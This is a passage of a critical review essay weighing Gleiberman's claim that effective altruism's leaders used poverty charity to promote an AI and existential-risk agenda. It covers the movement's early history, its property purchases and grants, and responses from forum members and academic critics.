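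Both accounts can therefore be true. The essay is still misleading about the movement, because MacAskill describes his own slow conversion without mentioning that his organisations had included existential risk among their causes for ten years. A newspaper reader would naturally conclude that the whole movement had converted as slowly as he had. Many did, and Gleiberman is right to partly blame him for that.

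### From early interest to founding purpose

Early interest in existential risk supports only the weaker form of Gleiberman's thesis. The stronger form requires evidence about why the founders set up their organisations.

One founder of the Centre came close to describing recruitment as a service to the AI cause. In the Centre's early years, this founder told potential donors that a good proportion of the community took the long run seriously and would give to, or work for, Bostrom's institute and MIRI. The founder argued that a dollar given to the Centre might therefore plausibly do significantly more than a dollar's worth of good in reducing existential risk. But the founder was addressing people who already cared about that risk, and a fundraiser could truthfully have told poverty donors that the community's growth would help their cause too.

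The surviving account of the Centre's creation, in *Why I give*, is more mundane. An early organiser recalls that Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed to become more professional to grow faster, and that the group registered them as one organisation "for flexibility and efficiency".

GiveWell fits Gleiberman's claim worst. In September 2013 its staff interviewed Shulman about existential risk and the moral importance of future generations, and GiveWell (2013) published the notes. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) shows Karnofsky still debating the subject with Yudkowsky four months later. Karnofsky drew a graph of human progress with a target far above the present level and said anything that threw the curve off course would be very bad. A global catastrophe could do this without killing everyone, so he thought the difference between a catastrophic and an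 existential risk "should not be considered a huge deal". He also found it "incredibly speculative" to say which risks belonged in which group.

That July, *The moral value of the far future* (2014), a post on GiveWell's public blog, reported that many effective altruists thought most of the people they could help had not yet been born. Karnofsky had changed his position by 2016. Gleiberman cites his post *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* among the posts she uses to document Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI.

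This looks like persuasion, and much of it happened in public. One would expect this if separate communities converged, and it contradicts Gleiberman's statement that the founders and core leaders had prioritised AI from the inception. She begins her own history of the movement with GiveWell's founders, so it would be hard for her to argue that they were never part of the core.

### What outsiders could have found

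Gleiberman calls the AI agenda "hidden in plain sight", so it matters how visible it was. In 2011 a Felicifia user posted a worksheet for comparing charities in a thread titled *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, and invited readers to change the assumptions. One reader objected that the calculation had too many unknowns. By 2012 the 80,000 Hours site had a page presenting the Future of Humanity Institute as a cause.

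Singer is a good test because he was the movement's most famous supporter and had every chance to notice. In 2013 he co-wrote an article with Beckstead and Matt Wage on preventing human extinction. The last chapter of his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do* discusses Bostrom's argument and MIRI's case for friendly AI in some detail. Yet he introduced these ideas as "the further reaches of conversations" among philosophically minded members, and added that if they led in strange directions, "never mind". Gleiberman concludes that he thought his colleagues were only exploring a thought experiment. Since 2019 he has expressed increasing alarm at how seriously they take these ideas.

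If Singer could read the arguments, write about them and still misjudge how much weight his allies gave them, a reader of newspaper columns was unlikely to judge it correctly. This is one of Gleiberman's better points, but it applies to the period before 2016. From that year, 80,000 Hours consistently put AI and existential risk at the top of its published list of the world's most pressing problems, and in 2025 it changed its strategy to concentrate on advanced AI. Someone who joins through 80,000 Hours today is very unlikely to mistake it for a poverty charity.

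### The companion paper and astronomical waste

In *Doing transhumanism better*, Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that leaders and funders use it to present a programme of superintelligent AI, human enhancement and space colonisation as the natural successor to foreign aid.

Gleiberman begins with a change in how transhumanists argued. In the 1980s and 1990s the best-known group, the Extropians, were libertarians who celebrated new technology and distrusted government. In 2002 James Hughes, who wanted a more democratic transhumanism, advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fair access. That year the organisation that became MIRI was already describing its plan to build superintelligent AI in the language of effective charity, asking, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more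 good?"

Gleiberman then turns to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He addressed it to utilitarians who want the greatest total of worthwhile lives, and his argument runs as follows:

1. A civilisation that spread through space could support vastly more people than Earth can.
2. Every delay therefore costs lives that would have been worth living. Bostrom estimated that colonising our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional lives.
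3. It seems to follow that utilitarians should speed up technology above all else.
4. But extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. Reducing existential risk should therefore come first.

A calculation shows why the fourth step reverses the third. Suppose that space could support a constant population for a billion years. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of the possible lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of them on average, as many as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

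Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so never developing the key technologies would be a catastrophe. He has said that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Gleiberman emphasises this half of his view. She argues that if building AI badly and never building it are both disasters, the only acceptable course is to build it well, which leaves no room to ask whether people want it at all.

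### Whether warnings about AI promote it

Gleiberman calls it *inoculation* when advocates admit a project's dangers in advance to protect it from criticism. She argues that people who warn that AI could end the world also make it sound powerful and imminent, and attract money and talent to it. She adds that safety researchers work on the same systems as other AI researchers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and she argues that OpenAI's products then set off an industry-wide race to build larger models. Another AI safety grantee, Pieter Abbeel, co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

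Events since 2023 have strengthened the part of this argument about effects. OpenAI and Anthropic, which she lists among the organisations the movement's funders supported, now make some of the world's most capable AI models. The movement's money helped people who were building advanced AI, though their safety work may have made those models less dangerous than a competitor's would have been.

The Trojan horse accusation is about motives, and later events count against it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a halt to developing superintelligence. Gleiberman names Yudkowsky as a source of the transhumanist agenda, and she quotes Soares saying in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to extinction. She also writes that effective altruists consider bans wrong-headed. Soares's two views are compatible,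 because a halt need not be permanent, and on Bostrom's reasoning even a very long delay is worth a small reduction in risk. But people who wanted to advertise a technology would be unlikely to ask governments to forbid it.

She could answer that a demand for a ban also makes superintelligence seem imminent. But then funding an AI company and trying to shut it down would both count as promotion, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Her claim about effects doesn't have this problem, and she allows that safety funding may speed up harm "inadvertently".

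### Houses and grants

Gleiberman's discussion paper treats spending as a guide to what leaders value. She reports that organisations in and around the movement spent over $44 million on places to hold events:

| Property | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Hill Mansion, California (2017) | Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI's sister organisation | $1.7 million |
| Wytham Abbey, near Oxford (April 2022) | Centre for Effective Altruism | £14,854,000 |
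| Lakeside Guest House, Oxford (June 2022) | Centre for Effective Altruism | £1.45 million |
| Rose Garden Inn, Berkeley (November 2022) | Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong | About $16.5 million |
| Chateau Hostacov, near Prague (2022) | Organisers of a summer programme for teenagers | About $3.5 million |

The purchase prices come to roughly $43 million, so her total probably includes some of the planned renovations.

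She also lists grants to members. Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers about $30,000 to $50,000 to create courses on effective altruism or longtermism. The Atlas Fellowship gave teenagers $50,000 each for their education. Other funds paid for therapy, personal assistants and shared offices, including $8.9 million for one near Harvard. Writers in the movement had once told readers that buying a cinema ticket or a new laptop deprived a poor child of the chance to live, so she has reason to call this spending a contradiction. Its defenders said that the recipients were protecting humanity's future and that their time was worth the expense.

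But four of the five purchases date from 2022, so they can't show what anyone intended in 2007 or 2012. The journalists' account of gradual drift fits this timing better than hers. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to the movement, was then promising huge sums for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy later explained, in a passage quoted under *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, that those promises had made money seem more abundant and lowered its standard for grants.

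FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Wytham Abbey closed as a conference centre not long afterwards. Open Philanthropy had made two grants totalling £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it, as part of its support for people working on global catastrophic risks. Max Daniel, who led the funder's later evaluation, recommended ending the centre's funding and selling the house. The owner, by then called Effective Ventures, announced the closure in 2024. It completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), 60% less than it had paid.

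Members disagreed about the reason for selling. Habryka, who had heard from people close to the decision, suspected that leaders were protecting their reputation and had never properly compared costs with benefits. Another member, who had supported the purchase, understood that the funder had made that comparison, and admitted underestimating the cost of staff and maintenance. Others thought it was reasonable to consider reputation, since a scandal can make it harder to do good. This resembles an argument Gleiberman describes, though in this case concern for the movement's image led it to sell a mansion.

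### How the money divides between causes

Gleiberman lists striking purchases but does not compare these sums with the movement's giving to global health, so the list is weak evidence of its priorities. In the companion paper, she estimates that Open Philanthropy, FTX and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations working on AI and existential risk. MacAskill writes in his 2022 essay that Giving What We Can had also raised hundreds of millions, for malaria nets, deworming and other causes.

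These figures are too rough to show which cause received more. They also differ in scope, since the first covers several large funders and the second covers a single organisation, leaving out most of what GiveWell and Open Philanthropy directed to the poor. Members of Giving What We Can chose where their own donations went, so their giving is better evidence about grassroots effective altruists than about the leaders. The best test of Gleiberman's thesis would be to examine how the leaders divided the money they controlled each year from 2012.

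Gleiberman writes that the movement had come to see donations to GiveWell's charities as "token support", useful mainly for its reputation. Some members may have seen them that way, but rough figures put the donations in the hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a token. The nets they funded protected families from malaria, whatever the movement's leaders thought about AI.

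## Replies from effective altruists and other critics of the movement

Effective altruists have barely responded to Gleiberman. Web searches turned up no published reply by MacAskill, Ord, Todd or any other leader she quotes. The most direct discussion began when an EA Forum member came across the paper by chance, found nothing about it on the forum and posted a summary. The member took Gleiberman to be arguing that work on global health is "basically a facade" that draws people into a far more controversial core.

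The summary wrongly dates the paper to January 2023, probably because of its series number, 2023.01. It came out in April. The summary also wrongly lists animal welfare as a concern of core members only. Gleiberman puts campaigns against factory farming on the public-facing side, though she says little about them because the rhetoric that made the movement famous was mostly about poverty. She associates core members with concern for the suffering of wild animals, insects and digital minds.

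Factory farming is one of the causes effective altruism promotes to the public, which is awkward for Gleiberman's thesis. Yudkowsky thought animal charities were as unsuitable for the movement's public face as existential risk. Leaders who chose its public causes purely to win approval would probably have left out farm animals.

### The comparison with conspiracy theories

One commenter, who had skimmed the paper, liked the background research but thought the conclusions were inaccurate and "too forced". The argument reminded the commenter of talk about the deep state, in which a secret "they" manipulates tens of thousands of people. The commenter also said that Gleiberman had not considered much more straightforward explanations.

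The commenter's comparison of Gleiberman to believers in a deep state is unfair, because she cites public web pages rather than asking readers to trust evidence that nobody can see, and she accepts that the people she criticises are sincere. The commenter agrees with her that effective altruism is more centralised than most movements, and wishes it had several big donors with different priorities, but expects some ten thousand members to define the movement's future collectively. They may do so, but the size of the later membership doesn't bear on her claim, which is about what a small group of founders wanted.

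The complaint about other explanations is stronger. Gleiberman does discuss members who joined out of concern about poverty and came to believe the arguments about AI, but she introduces their accounts, including Jeremy's statement that he never felt duped, by remarking that "the strategy appears effective". She then quotes members who did feel tricked as evidence of a bait-and-switch. If both reactions count as evidence of the strategy, we can't use members' reactions to test whether it existed.

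Gleiberman also writes that people who go deeper are "not gaining new knowledge so much as being indoctrinated into a belief system". She connects this with Yudkowsky's 2007 advice that a clear argument must start from what the audience already accepts and justify each further step. In her view, people can use this method to lead listeners into outlandish beliefs without ever checking them against reality. They can, but mathematics teachers use the same method. To show that someone is indoctrinating and not teaching, a critic has to find a bad step in the argument or show that the speaker hid where it was going. Gleiberman presents evidence that some speakers hid where their arguments were going. She doesn't examine the steps in any detail, and says that she left the content of the AI safety agenda for later work.

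*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) offers a simpler explanation of the kind the commenter wanted. It draws on 217 interviews from three projects, 61 of them for the research on AI safety, existential risk and transhumanism. One interviewee recalled that effective altruism was at first largely about expanding anti-poverty programmes that people believed had strong evidence behind them. Another described paying for costly trials that found "barely any difference", and thought people had "gotten tired of that level of rigour". On this account, some members turned to speculative causes because measuring the ordinary ones had disappointed them.

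Fatigue of this kind can't explain Ord, who was working at Bostrom's institute before he launched any charity, but it could explain many of the people who joined later. These are recollections, and Gleiberman avoided interviews because she expected guarded answers, but a complaint that colleagues have tired of rigour is fairly candid.

### Whether a broad principle has to be ambiguous

Another commenter accepted that the ambiguity was real and thought it was "inherent to EA". The central idea, to do as much good as possible with limited resources, is so broad that it leads to different conclusions once people add their own assumptions:

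- Someone who assumes that we can't influence the long-term future, or that doing so has little value, may conclude that the best use of money is GiveWell's charities or economic growth in poor countries.
- Someone who assumes that we can influence it, that it matters more than anything else, and that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it will end up with AI safety.

The commenter admitted that this makes it awkward to explain what effective altruism focuses on. The commenter's proposed solution was to avoid describing the movement as if it supported only one of the two programmes, which was already the advice in the EA Hub guide that Gleiberman cites.

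This is a good answer to her treatment of the definition. If the principle permits both programmes, MacAskill and the Centre had an honest reason to define it broadly. But the ambiguity can be both inherent and strategic. The word "natural" is inherently vague, for example, but a manufacturer can still print it on a food packet because shoppers will take it to mean "healthy". The commenter explains why "doing good" is vague, but a speaker who had already added the assumptions that lead to AI safety could still have told the audience so. The writers Brennan complained about, who used poverty examples but gave only to MIRI, apparently did not do so.

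Gleiberman also doubts that the principle is as open in practice as in theory. She quotes a forum user who wrote in 2021 that everyone reasonably familiar with the movement knows its causes are AI safety, pandemic preparedness, animal welfare and global poverty, not feminism, wildlife conservation or dental hygiene. Another member wrote in 2018 that someone who believed Fair Trade was the best cause would be misrepresenting effective altruism if they told people it was all about Fair Trade. A third, Plant, joked in 2022 that "you can have any view you want, so long as it's longtermism".

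These three remarks show that the movement has settled conclusions as well as a method, as one would expect of people who have been comparing causes for ten years. The list of four causes also fits the commenter's account better than Gleiberman's, because it includes global poverty. Only Plant's joke suggests that members had to favour the far future.

The underlying disagreement between Gleiberman and the commenter is whether the principle or the cause came first. The commenter thinks people start from the principle, add assumptions and arrive at a cause. Gleiberman thinks the leaders had already chosen the cause and were looking for wording that would sell it. She cites the 2022 debate about whether to promote "longtermism" or "existential risk", in which Scott Alexander said the two ideas rarely lead to different actions. She concludes that the choice between them was only about messaging.

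But people often reach the same practical conclusion from different premises. A vegetarian may object to killing animals or to the emissions from cattle, and that doesn't make either reason a sales pitch. Supporting Gleiberman's order of events would require evidence that leaders kept a cause after giving up the argument for it. Karnofsky's public change of mind about AI fits the commenter's order better.

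### Answers to similar charges

Some defenders of effective altruism have answered accusations close to Gleiberman's without addressing her. In late 2023 the essayist Freddie deBoer called the movement a "shell game". He argued that "generating the most human good" is an almost tautological description of what every moral person tries to do. He concluded that effective altruism shares its admirable qualities with everyone who does charitable work, and that nothing peculiar to it is admirable.

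Alexander replied that December in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* (2023). He thought the goals were much less common in practice than deBoer supposed. In his description, an effective altruist gives a fixed share of income to charity or takes a charitable job, and thinks hard about which charities matter most. Many people would call these things obvious, but few do them. Chappell similarly calls the movement's core ideas excellent and "widely neglected".

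DeBoer would struggle to answer this by repeating that everyone agrees, since agreeing is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income. But the reply doesn't help much against Gleiberman, who never denies that the movement's donors did something unusual. She complains that leaders used the donors' reputation to promote another cause, and that when critics attack the work on AI, defenders retreat to the claim that effective altruism only means helping others. She calls this a *motte-and-bailey*, after the medieval castle whose defenders fell back from an exposed courtyard to a fortified mound.

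Sebo's suggestion that effective altruism is partly esoteric comes closer to Gleiberman's subject. The idea has a long history in ethics. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a utilitarian might sometimes be right to do, and to recommend privately, something it would be wrong to advocate in public. If actions are judged by their results, discretion seems right when openness would lead to worse ones.

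This gives effective altruists a possible motive for the conduct Gleiberman alleges, even if they are sincere. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that saying so will drive recruits away, has a reason to talk about malaria instead. Many people in the movement would reject that reasoning, because an organisation that asks for donations needs its donors' trust and loses it when they feel misled. Habryka's remark about "implicit promises" reflects a similar sense of obligation to outsiders.

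### Her place among the academic critics

Before Gleiberman, most academic critics of effective altruism had written about charity. She sorts their work by subject. Some objected that the movement relied too much on randomised trials or ignored work that is hard to measure. Others said it treated the symptoms of poverty and left the political causes alone, and moral philosophers debated how much we owe to strangers. She sets this work aside because, she writes, it does not address "the actually-existing EA movement". She also thinks the critics' mistake helped the movement. When scholars said that effective altruists cared only about trials, members could point to forum discussions where they had been saying for years that trials were not everything.

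Gleiberman lists the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein among the critics who wrote about politics and systemic change. In 2016 Rubenstein wrote of the movement's "hidden curriculum", a term from education research for the lessons a school conveys without stating them. Gleiberman's thesis sounds similar, but she alleges that the movement's leaders knew what their audience was learning and had planned it, whereas teachers can pass on a hidden curriculum without knowing it.

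The philosopher Alice Crary is on the same list for *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). Crary attacks the consequentialism behind the movement, the view that acting rightly means producing the best results. She argues that consequentialists imagine they can judge from "the point of view of the universe", detached from any particular life, and that their talk of doing the "most good" is confused. Gleiberman sets this objection aside too quickly. The case for AI safety depends on comparing enormous numbers of possible lives, so an objection to adding up good in this way applies to core effective altruism at least as much as to malaria nets.

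In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary calls longtermism an "outgrowth" of a movement that "originally focused" on global poverty and factory farms. Gleiberman rejects the view that the movement drifted in this way. One member of the EA Forum replied that if Crary was right, a group that had saved more than 200,000 lives should change its focus rather than disband. That reply defends the movement's results, but a leader could have helped save those lives and still misled people about his priorities.

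Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, discusses practices such as greenwashing, in which companies advertise good works to improve their image. She then says that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong, and gives effective altruism as an example. She blames its assumptions, which she traces to mainstream economics and consequentialism. Gleiberman also grants that effective altruists mean well, but she describes a use of poverty charities that is much closer to greenwashing.

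Gleiberman credits several critics who had already written about the movement's links to transhumanism, including Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who published a critique of the concept of existential risk in 2021. She also names the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whose 2015 essay she lists among the critiques of charity as well. The critics she says saw the real movement therefore overlap with those she says missed it.

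In 2024 Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru published a much larger genealogy. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru and Torres add that supporters of this pursuit use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. This use of language is very close to what Gleiberman calls a glittering generality.

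Gebru and Torres look at where ideas came from, while Gleiberman looks at what particular people wrote about how to present them, so the two projects need different evidence. Showing that ideas share an origin would not establish whether someone who wrote an article on malaria nets in 2013 was concealing an interest in AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all. These doubts are no reason to discount Brennan's earlier complaint about introductory articles, which concerned how individual writers behaved.

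The charge of image management wasn't new. Seven months before Gleiberman's paper, Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) said that the movement placed "a huge emphasis on marketing, public relations and 'brand-management'". Gleiberman supports the charge with hundreds of dated posts, organisational guides and archived pages, arranged so that readers can compare what people told the public with what they told each other. Unlike the other academic criticisms, hers would not apply if every leader had been candid, so it depends more on reading individual remarks correctly.

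### What others have done with the paper

The paper reached a wider audience in May 2024, when Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, based a Techdirt article on it. She mistakenly calls the paper a dissertation and reproduces many of its quotations. She also goes further than Gleiberman, alleging that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members, and that talk of existential risk helped them "become rich".

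Weiss-Blatt does add some useful evidence. In November 2012 MacAskill wrote on LessWrong that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing, but that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", existential risk dwarfs global poverty. So he already understood what the arguments implied, though he said so on a public forum and put it conditionally. Weiss-Blatt quotes the whole sentence early in her article, but she leaves out the "if" when she repeats it in her conclusions, which turns it into a flat statement of his priorities.

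She also quotes more of Sam Hilton's 2020 comment than Gleiberman does. Hilton had felt that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI". This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about bait-and-switch, because he described his own dealings with one of the movement's main organisations. But it is one person's impression, and 80,000 Hours already put AI at the top of its public list of problems at the time.

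Weiss-Blatt quotes nothing that shows a plan from day one or concerns anyone's wealth. She had some encouragement from Gleiberman, who had already called the movement a Trojan horse in the companion paper. But Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good, and warned in the same passage that one group's idea of the good may be another's nightmare. Weiss-Blatt repeats the warning but omits the statement about their sincerity.

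One reader of the article illustrated Gleiberman's point about language by comparing "effective altruism" to "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for warning a company about a flaw before publishing it. The reader thought that in both cases a particular group had claimed an ordinary phrase as its own, since nobody wants ineffective altruism or irresponsible disclosure.

Scholars have taken less notice of the paper. Web searches found no academic work from 2024 to 2026 that cites it, though they can miss citations that a specialist database would catch. Gleiberman thanks Taillandier for comments on a draft of the companion paper, but the 2025 article by Taillandier and colleagues does not cite Gleiberman. It does cite Rubenstein, Schuster and Woods, and Gebru and Torres.

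They also explain the turn to AI differently. They found two competing views of philanthropy within the movement. Some members hoped for technological breakthroughs that would radically change society, while others wanted experts to manage steady progress. They take the disputes over causes as evidence that effective altruists disagreed about what philanthropy should be. Gleiberman acknowledges such disputes but thinks the same small circle kept winning them.
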